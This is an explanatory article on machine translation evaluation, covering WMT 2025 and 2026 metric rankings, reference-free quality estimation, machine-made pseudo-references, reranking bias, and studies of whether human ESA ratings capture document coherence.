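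DiIanni and Deutsch acknowledge that PDP is sensitive to outliers. To compare it with pairwise accuracy, they treated extra rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics, assuming a good measure should rank them highest. On the 2023 English–German data, PDP ranked the two extra rounds first and second, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

### The 2025 results

The 2025 test still used pairwise accuracy for segments. This table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

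| Metric | Reference? | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, without | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA V2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
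| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, without | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Control: sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control: sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

TASER prompts o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. YiSi-1 compares vectors for the individual words of the output and the reference. GPT-4.1 ranked whole systems best without any reference, but chrF was clearly better at ranking translations of the same paragraph. CometKiwi did worse at both kinds of ranking than a control that is not given the source.

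The low segment scores of some LLM judges probably reflect tied scores more than bad judgment. The source-only control gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right only when the humans also tied, which happened for about 19% of pairs. A metric that guessed at random and never tied would get about half of the remaining 81%, or 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.176, although both ranked systems well. They probably often gave several translations of a paragraph the same score.

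Ties may also help explain why string metrics did so much better than in earlier years. In the 2024 English–German data, where segments were single sentences, humans gave many translations equal scores. The source-only control, which amounts to assuming that everything is a tie, had an accuracy of 0.429, while chrF and BLEU both had 0.431. The longer, harder passages of 2025 produced fewer ties and gave chrF more text to count, which reduces noise.

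Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and offer similar explanations: difficult texts, longer and fewer segments, and more languages with a wider range of quality. They ruled out SPA as the cause because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave chrF almost the same score for systems (0.783). Their choice of inputs may also have contributed. Humans rated only the half on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF, which left out the passages where chrF would have had the least difference to detect.

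They also found that if two systems differ by 2.8 points of chrF, there is an 80% chance that the human ratings also differ significantly. But a gap of only 0.66 points gives an 80% chance that a significance test on the chrF scores will find a difference. For BLEU, the two thresholds are 3.0 and 0.87. Many statistically significant gains in published papers may therefore be too small for raters to confirm.

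### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* quotes results from the WMT organizers' 2026 findings for the eight language pairs that WMT asked teams to prioritize: Czech into German and Vietnamese, Chinese into Japanese, and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi.

| Metric | Reference? | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
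| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| BLEU on word pieces | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| GEMBA-style prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

Reference-free metrics are at both the top and the bottom of this table, so that label alone is a poor guide to a metric's accuracy. *Hy-MT3* concludes that all LLM-based evaluators clearly beat conventional metrics, but the Llama judge scored below chrF and COMET-22. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. The Hy-MT3 team's judge, TransRubric, checks each translation against a detailed list of error types. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, it averaged 0.832, just 0.002 more than the organizers got from the same model.

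The average can mislead, because a metric whose scores are unrelated to translation quality has a PDP near 0 but an SPA of about 0.5. The two columns also suit different users. For ranking systems, chrF was only 0.034 behind the best judge, so a developer who has a reference loses little by using chrF. For judging individual paragraphs, it was 0.135 behind.

In 2025, chrF beat GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 at the segment level, but the order has since reversed. Newer models probably account for much of the change, but WMT also switched its measure from pairwise accuracy to PDP. A judge that gives two similar translations the same score loses a point under pairwise accuracy if the humans slightly preferred one, but loses very little under PDP. Raters also now see three translations at once, which makes the differences between their scores more reliable. Running the 2025 accuracy measure on the 2026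 scores would show how much of the reversal comes from the models.

### The same model with and without a reference

Comparing Gemini with chrF tests a new language model against a formula from 2015, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reference. Comparing related metrics that differ mainly in whether they use a reference comes closer:

| Metrics | Test | With reference | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
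| COMET-22 and CometKiwi | 2024 English–German, segments (PDP) | 0.322 | 0.288 |
| MetricX-24 | 2024 English–German, segments (PDP) | 0.383 | 0.349 |
| xCOMET | 2024 English–German, segments (PDP) | 0.443 | 0.397 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi | 2025, systems (SPA) | 0.709 | 0.526 |
| MetricX-25 | 2025, systems (SPA) | 0.727 | 0.681 |
| TASER | 2025, systems (SPA) | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi | 2026, systems (SPA) | 0.862 | 0.724 |

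The reference helped in every case. In 2025 it helped the oldest metrics most and the reasoning model least. COMET-22 and CometKiwi learned from the same ratings, so age alone cannot explain CometKiwi's last place in 2026. But CometKiwi poorly represents current trained metrics. MetricX-25 without a reference averaged 0.602 over the two levels in 2025, above CometKiwi's 0.505 but below chrF's 0.672. *PEAR* (Proietti, 2026) reports that a small metric built to compare translations with each other outperforms far larger QE models and reference-based metrics.

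Even TASER's small gain from references is uncertain. English–Italian and English–Maasai, the two 2025 pairs without references, gave the reference-based version no extra information. It still beat the reference-free version by 0.028 at the system level and 0.035 at the segment level. On pairs with references, its lead was 0.013 at the system level and 0.050 at the segment level. Some of its advantage must therefore come from other differences between the versions, or from chance.

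The 2026 figures in *Hy-MT3* do not include any strong LLM judge scored both with and without a reference. One entrant that the paper does not mark as reference-free, the ensemble bytepop_pro10, averaged 0.826, about the same as the best reference-free judges. Yet the Hy-MT3 team gives TransRubric a reference when comparing translation systems on test sets that have one, including WMT's.

### Machine-made references

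chrF's weaker showing in 2026 could also be the fault of its references, since WMT had replaced translations written from scratch with corrected or selected machine output. The 2025 data show how much this could matter. In five language pairs, including English to Estonian and Icelandic, raters scored the reference above every machine translation. In three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German), they ranked it in the middle of the field. Lavie and colleagues found that chrF's agreement with raters on systems was 0.152 lower in the second group, and BLEU's was 0.151 lower. COMET-22, which also reads the source, lost only 0.043.

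Several small LLM judges did much better in the second group, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.199. They used no reference, so reference quality cannot explain the improvement. They probably did better because they understand Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian and Icelandic. If so, the two groups differ in more than the quality of their references.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) made what they call pseudo-references for ten language pairs in the 2026 test that had no human reference. They also made them for six pairs that had one, to compare the two kinds of reference.

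Seven models, each with up to five prompts, translated 3,277 documents, for a total of 26 combinations of model and prompt. Three QE models (MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL) then scored about 80,000 candidate translations, and a program picked one per document. The final version of the program picked mainly by MetricX score. If a pick was among the worst 5% for its language pair, and a version corrected by GPT-5.5 scored at least as well, the program used the corrected version instead. This happened for only 29 documents.

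To test the result, Kanojia and colleagues ranked the competing systems by chrF and compared this ranking with the human one. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, they could rank 30 systems with either the machine-made pseudo-references or the human references. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human references, so the pseudo-references do not seem to have put chrF at a disadvantage, at least for ranking systems. Over all 16 pairs and 38 systems, tau was only 0.63. The study did not test segment-level agreement or neural metrics.

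A pseudo-reference is therefore a compromise between paying a translator and having no reference, but it favors the models that helped write it. GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of the pseudo-references, had the highest chrF score of any system (64.0) but came eighth in the human evaluation. Kanojia and colleagues limited each model to a quarter of the set and published the origin of every reference, so other researchers can leave out a model's contributions when evaluating it.

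### Languages and domains that QE handles badly

The work on pseudo-references also exposed a serious weakness in QE. An early version of the selection program combined the rankings of MetricX and CometKiwi. When Kanojia and colleagues ran a language identifier over its choices, it flagged 154 documents as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were Indonesian documents it had mistaken for Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The QE models had ranked fluent text in a related or neighboring language, one with far more training data, above a correct translation.

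They fixed this with a penalty. For each candidate c, the program takes its MetricX score relative to the other candidates for the same document, z(c), in standard deviations above the average. If the identifier detects the wrong language, the program subtracts three times the identifier's confidence, p(c):

F(c) = z(c) − 3 × p(c)

A Russian candidate might score 1.5 standard deviations above the average, with the language identifier 98% sure that it is not Kazakh. The penalty lowers its score to 1.5 − 2.94 = −1.44, so a Kazakh candidate at 1.2 ranks above it. With the penalty, no wrong-language documents remained, and the average MetricX score was still slightly better than with the early version.

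References do not reliably prevent this kind of failure. In 2025, some systems wrote Serbian in the wrong script or mixed several languages in their Bhojpuri output. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could pick out translations that raters had given fewer than 10 points out of 100. The F1 scores were:

| | English–Bhojpuri | English–Serbian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second human rater | 78% | 86% |
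| Claude 4 | 61% | 73% |
| CometKiwi | 58% | 55% |
| chrF, with a human reference | 36% | 17% |
| GEMBA V2 | 25% | 29% |

Lavie and colleagues chose the cutoff for each metric that maximized its F1 score, so the metrics would do worse in real use. Results also vary widely among LLM judges, which is a reason to test a judge on the language in question before relying on it.

Nobody yet knows which judge to choose for the smallest languages. Garland and Berger could not determine whether the newest models handle these languages better than slightly older ones. They entered two versions of their judge in 2026, one that uses GPT-5.4 for every language and one that switches to the newer GPT-5.6 Terra for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

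Critics also doubt QE in specialized domains. *Fine-tuned machine translation metrics struggle in unseen domains*, a 2024 paper led by Zouhar, raises this objection, which still holds for fine-tuned metrics. CometKiwi was trained mostly on ratings of WMT translations from 2017 to 2019, when the main task was news translation. Of the 3,277 documents for which Kanojia and colleagues built references, 2,090 were transcripts of speech, 737 were social media threads and only 259 were news. This mismatch may be one reason CometKiwi finished last. An LLM judge is not fine-tuned to a single domain in this way, but neither year's averages show how well it judges contracts or medical texts.

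### Systems that optimize for the metric

Many translation systems now produce several candidates and submit the one that a QE model scores highest, a method called reranking. Others use a metric as a reward in training. Either way, the system's output reflects the metric's mistakes, and the same metric will then overrate it.

Picking the candidate with the highest QE score raises the score more than the true quality. Suppose a candidate's QE score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed across the candidates for one passage, with standard deviations s and e. The best of 16 candidates then scores on average 1.77 × √(s² + e²) above the mean, but only a share s²/(s² + e²) of that gain is an improvement in true quality. With s = e = 5 points, reranking raises the QE score by 12.5 points and the true quality by 6.2. With a less accurate QE model (e = 10),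 the score rises by 19.7 points and the quality by only 3.9.

The organizers of the 2025 test warned about this when they published provisional results based on automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) notes that the ranking may be biased toward systems that use reranking. Lavie and colleagues later measured the effect by recomputing SPA without the systems that might have been tuned on a metric, which left mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services:

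| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 fell from 0.080 to 0.016, so much of its apparent strength in 2025 came from a handicap that affected the learned metrics. COMET-22 uses a reference, and it suffered from the same problem as the QE models. Having a reference therefore does not protect a metric that developers optimize for. chrF escapes largely because few developers now train systems to maximize it.

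The pseudo-references give an even clearer example, because the program that selected them was a reranker. WMT's raters scored the selected translations like those of a competing system. Translations selected from a frontier model scored within two points of the strongest systems on the ESA scale. Those selected from an open model specialized in translation scored 14 to 17 points behind, and 24 points behind on transcripts of speech. The documents where the program chose the open model were no harder than the others, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations scored almost the same on both groups (82.8 and 82.5).

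Three of the specialized models, TranslateGemma, HY-MT and Tower-Plus, supplied nearly half of the selected documents. Kanojia and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned the candidate systems on the same kinds of metrics that were then used to choose among them.

MetricX was chosen because it did best on the 2025 data. Among the translations that raters liked best for each paragraph, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.495, compared with 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. CometKiwi is therefore little better than chance at choosing among good candidates.

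Evaluators can reduce the bias by using a metric that played no part in building the system. LLM judges are currently suitable because their SPA hardly changed in the 2025 comparison. However, Kanojia and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges prefer their own output to equally good output from other models, so a judge should not rank its own developer's systems.

### Distinctions that the source does not make

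A reference can settle a gender or word sense that a single sentence leaves open, but the surrounding text often does the same for a QE model, as Raunak and colleagues' results with longer windows suggest. Sometimes even the whole document lacks the needed information. For example, the English "I was tired" becomes "Я устал" in Russian if the speaker is a man and "Я устала" if the speaker is a woman, and the English document may never indicate which is right.

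When the document never reveals the speaker's sex, both translations are correct. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that the source determines which interpretations are allowed, and that penalizing every alternative to the reference "conflates faithfulness to the source with conformity to the reference". It adds that a faithful translation should preserve an ambiguity where the target language can do so naturally. Avoiding the choice in Russian would mean rewording the sentence. QE is the fairer method when the source allows both translations.

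The objection to QE is stronger when the translator knew something that the text does not contain. Most of the 2026 test documents are transcripts of videos or social media posts with screenshots, and raters judged the translations with these in view. They could see that the speaker was a woman and mark the masculine "устал" as an error, which a judge that reads only the transcript would miss. A translator who had seen the video would have written "устала", but chrF would only slightly lower the score of a system that wrote "устал", because the two words differ by one letter.

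A pseudo-reference may not contain the right form either, because the models that wrote the candidates never saw the videos. Kanojia and colleagues gave some of these models a written description of the video or screenshot. GPT-5.5's average MetricX penalty was 4.45 both with and without the description. The description may still have helped, because MetricX takes only text as input and cannot reward a correct guess about who is speaking. WMT also supplied the videos and screenshots to metric developers, so a judge that can process them could check the speaker's sex without a reference.

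## Do human ratings of documents capture document quality?

Researchers judge metrics by their agreement with human ratings. If raters give a coherent chapter and an incoherent one the same score, a metric that ignores coherence will look as good as one that detects it, and may look better than one that subtracts points for incoherence. The WMT results for chrF, QE models and LLM judges therefore depend on what raters record when they read a whole document.

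### Single sentences and whole documents in 2018

In 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its Chinese–English news system had reached parity with professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had scored isolated sentences, and the average scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested whether this result depended on showing raters one sentence at a time.

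The researchers sampled news articles originally written in Chinese, with about eight sentences each, and hired professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translation with the human translation. Four raters saw the source and chose the version that expressed its meaning more adequately. Four others saw only the English and chose the better English. Raters could declare a tie. Each rater judged 50 whole documents and 104 single sentences, plus some control items in which the researchers had scrambled the words of one version.

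| | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning, single sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 |
| Meaning, whole documents | 74 | 22 | 104 |
| English, single sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 |
| English, whole documents | 44 | 57 | 99 |

Raters who judged the meaning of single sentences slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who judged the meaning of whole documents significantly preferred the human translation. The sentence rows count only two raters each, because the others had already seen the documents containing their sentences. But both raters in the first row chose the machine less often when they read whole documents, and their combined share of votes for it fell from 50% to 36%. When judging the English, raters preferred the human translation in both settings, and the main change with whole documents was that ties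 replaced some votes for the machine.

One six-sentence article was about a new app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences may mark down "Twitter Move Car", but cannot know that the machine used three different names for the same app.

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name the same. Current systems that translate a whole document at once may be much closer to human translators in this respect. The study's lasting result is that raters gave different verdicts on the same two translators depending on how much text they saw.

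### Segment scores with the document in view

Läubli and colleagues recommended shifting toward rating whole documents, but they explained why researchers had avoided it. A rater who gives one verdict on each of 50 documents reads about 400 sentences in each version to produce 50 data points, while scoring the sentences separately produces 400.

Kim and colleagues add that early attempts to score whole documents suffered from low agreement between raters, and they cite the 2018 study as an example. Agreement in that study was poor, but no worse for documents than for sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.13 for documents and 0.14 for sentences when raters judged meaning, and 0.32 for documents and 0.13 for sentences when they judged the English.

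WMT settled on a compromise: raters see the document but score each segment, and the document's score is the mean of its segment scores. The idea is that each score contains two parts:

segment score = score the segment would get alone + effect of the surrounding text

If a character's name changes in the fourth of six segments, the rater should notice and take points off that segment. But because the document's score is the average of its segment scores, the same deduction lowers it less in a longer document. Taking 20 points off one segment lowers the average by 3.3 points in a six-segment article and by 0.5 in a 40-segment chapter, although a changed name may confuse the reader of a chapter more.

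At WMT in 2025, the document disappeared from the calculation altogether. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a system's score as the average over all its rated segments. The documents also varied a great deal. These are the figures for the English texts in the four domains that raters covered:

| Domain | Documents | Segments |
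| --- | --- | --- |
| News | 14 | 94 |
| Fiction | 2 | 85 |
| Social media | 9 | 91 |
| Speech | 62 | 62 |

Every speech document is a single segment of about 145 words, so its score can reflect coherence within a paragraph but not across paragraphs. The two fiction documents are the first two chapters of one amateur story.

For the two language pairs rated with MQM, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, the organizers showed raters at most 12 source sentences per document to prevent fatigue. They cut fiction into chunks of that size and treated each chunk as a separate document. A rater could have noticed that a name was translated differently in two chunks only if they happened to rate both and remembered the first.

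Some raters also worked very fast. English–Ukrainian raters spent 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 source words a minute, including the time to read the translation, mark errors and choose a score. English–Chinese raters took five times as long per word.

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted how well raters agreed with each other. The correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, probably largely because the systems differed more in some languages than in others. The Arabic systems' scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, so any two readers would agree about most of them. The Chinese systems' scores ranged only from 70.5 to 88.4, and the correlation was 0.23.

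The raters gave fiction the highest scores. The best system for English–Chinese got 98.3 for the story and 87.7 for news. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the story may have been easier, because they had too little fiction to select difficult passages as they did for news. They also suggest that raters who look for errors may give a high score to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice.

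### Coherent documents and mixed ones

If the surrounding text affects segment scores, the scores should fall when that text stops fitting together. Kim and colleagues tested this with news, social media and fiction from the English–Korean data in WMT's 2025 test. Nine systems and one human translator had each translated 307 segments from 23 documents, giving 3,070 translations.

Raters scored each translation under three conditions: as a segment alone, in a document translated entirely by one system, and in a mixed document, in which a program had drawn each segment at random from a different system's translation. The source and the order of the segments stayed the same. Ten professional translators, all native Korean speakers, produced 18,420 ratings with ESA, and nobody told them that some documents were mixed.

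Such mixing is easy to notice in Korean because the ending of the main verb shows how formally the speaker addresses the listener. In three consecutive segments from a social media thread, Gemini used the plain form each time. The mixed version used Gemini's plain form, then GPT-4.1's formal polite form, then another system's informal polite form, roughly like switching from a diary to a news broadcast to a chat with a neighbor.

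| Condition | Mean score | Errors per segment | Major errors | Segments without errors | Seconds per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segment alone | 85.56 | 2.36 | 0.63 | 12.8% | 76 |
| Coherent document | 86.11 | 2.31 | 0.55 | 15.5% | 61 |
| Mixed document | 86.93 | 2.37 | 0.53 | 15.7% | 56 |

Mixed documents scored slightly higher than coherent ones. Raters also did not mark more errors near the joins between segments. The first and last fifths of segments contained 50.1% of the marks in coherent documents and 50.0% in mixed ones.

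### How the equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two scores are the same, because a small study often fails to detect a real difference. Kim and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the true difference is at least 3 points in one direction or the other and checks whether the data contradict both possibilities.

The test used 308 pairs in which the same rater had scored a segment in both kinds of document. The coherent version scored 1.00 point lower on average, with a standard error of about 0.64. This difference is 3.1 standard errors above −3 and 6.3 below +3. Each comparison requires a distance of about 1.65 standard errors, so both pass easily. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −2.05 to +0.04, lies between −3 and +3.

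Three points is a generous margin for comparing systems, because eight of the nine gaps between neighboring translators in the coherent ranking were smaller. But the conclusion does not depend on the margin. The upper end of the interval is +0.04, so any gain a coherent document gets under ESA is too small to matter.

The 14 automatic metrics also scored the two kinds of document alike, and each ranked the systems identically in both conditions. This was almost inevitable for six of them, because they don't process the neighboring segments of a translation. chrF, CometKiwi and the ordinary versions of MetricX and xCOMET score each segment by itself, and GEMBA V2 processes the source document but only one segment of the translation.

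The other eight are a fairer test, with some exceptions. The document version of xCOMET truncates its input at 512 tokens and scored both kinds of document very low, at about 0.16. Kim and colleagues used a margin of 3 points for the document versions of MetricX, although they had used 0.5 for the ordinary versions. Neither would have passed with 0.5, but the differences did not favor the coherent documents. The most telling result is that FALCON, an LLM judge that reads the full document and applies nine discourse criteria, gave the two kinds of document scores that differed by 0.04 points on a scale of 100.

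Human rankings of the translators differed slightly between coherent and mixed documents. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.778, which means that five of the 45 pairs of translators switched order. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.539 to 0.911, so the true agreement could be below 0.667, the minimum the researchers had set.

Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to pairs with nearly equal scores. This explains some reversals but not the largest, in which a system called IRB-MT led another, Yolu, by 5.9 points in coherent documents but trailed it by 0.5 in mixed ones. With 23 source documents, this reversal may still be due to chance. The surrounding text could also affect particular systems' scores in ways that cancel out in the overall mean.

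### Why the scores did not fall

One possible explanation is that the mixed documents did not read as inconsistent. To check this, Kim and colleagues made 102 pairs of passages, each showing the same six segments once from a single system and once mixed. Three researchers who did not know how the passages had been made chose the one that read like the work of one consistent translator. They picked the single-system passage in 89 pairs (87.3%) and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.73).

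Kim and colleagues conclude that readers can perceive the inconsistency but that ESA gives them no way to record it. They also found signs that raters had used the surrounding text. Scores for segments shown alone accounted for 52% of the variance in scores from mixed documents, but only 20% in scores from coherent ones. Raters seem to have judged the mixed documents segment by segment and the coherent ones partly as wholes.

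Agreement between raters also suggests that the extra variation was not only carelessness, which should have lowered agreement on both whole documents and single segments. For coherent documents, alpha was 0.19 for raters' whole-document averages and 0.15 for single-segment scores, and the whole-document figure was higher than in either of the other conditions. The comparison with mixed documents is less informative because each rater saw a different mixture. All these values are far below 0.667, the usual minimum for reliable ratings.

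The claim that ESA has no place for coherence is too strong, because the Korean guidelines told raters to check the consistency of terms and names, the logical flow, the level of formality and the overall coherence. They gave an example of each and told raters to mark a span and lower the segment's score when they found a violation. Raters could therefore record these problems, but they did not do so more often for mixed documents.

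Raters may not penalize a change in formality between segments for several reasons. If segment 5 uses the plain form and segment 6 the formal one, each is correct by itself, and a rater has to decide which to mark as the error. Raters looking for mistranslations may also overlook a change that they would notice if asked about it. Or they may notice it and not mind much.

The control experiment cannot separate these explanations. It used three judges who were separate from the ten translators who did the ratings. The judges saw the two versions together, which makes a shift in formality much easier to notice, whereas the translators scored one version at a time. The judges also said which passage was more consistent, not which was better. The 87.3% shows that people could see the inconsistency when they were looking for it.

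The metrics also agreed more closely with raters on the mixed documents. chrF's tau with the human ranking rose from 0.67 for coherent documents to 0.89 for mixed ones, CometKiwi's rose from 0.22 to 0.33, and tau rose for every other metric compared this way. Metrics agree best with people who judge one segment at a time, so published correlations may overstate how well metrics predict people's opinions of a whole text.

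### How far the Korean result extends

Kim and colleagues studied one language pair and one protocol, ESA. They chose Korean because its formality, omitted pronouns and names depend heavily on context, so if ESA scores reflect inconsistency in any language, they should do so in Korean. The result may therefore hold for other languages, but they have not tested any, nor have they tested MQM with explicit categories for discourse errors.

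The fiction ratings, 44.6% of the total, came from only two source documents. Agreement between the coherent and mixed rankings fell from 0.78 for news to 0.64 for social media and 0.56 for fiction, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to conclude that context matters more in fiction. The researchers also divided long documents into shorter ones, so the study does not show how raters respond to a full chapter.

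Mixing creates only one kind of fault, inconsistency in formality, terminology and the form of names. It leaves the sentences in order and all the content in place. A pronoun that refers to the wrong person is equally wrong in both versions. ESA scores might reflect missing paragraphs or a scrambled argument better than a change of style.

Ahrii Kim, who led the study, had already worked on document-level error categories for human raters in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (2025). As the title suggests, almost any sentence has relevant context, but knowing it seldom changes the rating. Kim and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that loosely defined discourse criteria lead to low agreement and inconsistent results. Adding a "coherence" category to the rating form is therefore unlikely to solve this problem.

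### Contrastive ESA and slower ratings

Contrastive ESA, the side-by-side format that WMT uses for 2026, also has new guidelines that tell raters to check that technical terms stay consistent across a document. Raters can also return to earlier screens and revise their scores, which helps if they notice only in the third document that a system has been repeating a mistake.

Zouhar and colleagues first tested the new instructions with one translation per screen. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 under the old instructions. Raters took 167 seconds per segment instead of 151. In a larger test, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the difference between raters from 20.0 to 17.0 points. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a system's score by about half a point on average, which is small compared with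 the gaps between most systems.

These improvements are in speed and noise. The test used 38 English documents of one to four segments, with no fiction, so it provides little evidence about long texts. Raters still score each segment, and the system's score is still an average of those scores.

The side-by-side layout may still help raters judge coherence, since it resembles the comparison in which Kim and colleagues' judges spotted the mixed passages. A rater can see when a name stays the same in one column but changes in the next. Nobody has yet reported giving mixed documents to raters who use contrastive ESA, although the experiment would be simple.

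Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that raters mainly need more expertise and more time. They had 13 professional linguists re-rate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test, with eight translations of each segment on screen. The linguists gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency, rated each error from 1 to 5, and could label an error as an inconsistency. A second group, without the same professional qualifications, used ESA:

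| Raters | Median minutes per segment | Errors per segment | Groups of distinguishable translators, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT 2024 (ESA) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Second group (ESA) | 2.46 | 3.34 | 6 |
| Linguists (new protocol) | 6.31 | 4.66 | 7 |

The first two rows use nearly the same protocol, so most of the improvement came from the raters and the time they spent, and less from the new form. The separate scores also show that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy but not in fluency, a difference that a single score would hide. In 2018, too, the human translation's lead was clearest among raters who saw only the English. But the linguists also scored one segment at a time, and Popov and colleagues did not test whether the linguists would penalize a document that changes style halfway through.

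The labels that metrics must predict have the same limit. Garland and Berger define an error-free segment as one with an ESA score of at least 85 and no marked error, a definition modeled on one of WMT's 2026 tasks. Under that definition, every segment of a document can be error-free even if each paragraph uses a different but acceptable name for the same company.

### What a document rating would need

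To capture coherence, raters have to be asked about it. Kim and colleagues asked judges which of two versions reads like one translator's work, and the judges agreed far better than the translators did on ESA scores. Some of that difference arises because choosing between two versions is easier than scoring one out of 100. Still, specific questions, such as whether names stay the same or whether the characters address each other consistently, should produce better agreement than a request to rate coherence in general.

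Raters would also need a way to link two places in a document. In ESA, the rater marks a span within one segment, but translating the same name as "Hunan" in the first paragraph and "Lake South" in the third is a single error. A mark that links both places would spare the rater from deciding which segment contains the error, and would show metric developers which distant passages a metric must compare.

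The document score should stay separate from the average of the segment scores. Nobody knows how much a changed name should count relative to a mistranslated sentence, and the answer surely differs between a novel and a weather report. A combined score would set that weighting inside a formula, where readers would not see it.

The hardest problem is the cost of rating enough documents. WMT's 2025 English test had 270 segments of news, fiction and social media from only 25 documents. If raters compared two systems on all 25 and had no ties, one system would have to win at least 18 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the 2018 study, raters who judged meaning in whole documents and did not call a tie chose the human translation 58% of the time. An evaluator would need about 275 documents to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that size. Asking more people to rate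 the same 25 documents would make each verdict more reliable but would not make the texts more varied.

Kim and colleagues do not propose a replacement for ESA, but their mixed documents could be used to check any new protocol routinely, much as scrambled sentences were used in 2018 to catch inattentive raters. Organizers could add a few mixed documents to each campaign without telling the raters, and see whether raters give them lower document scores.
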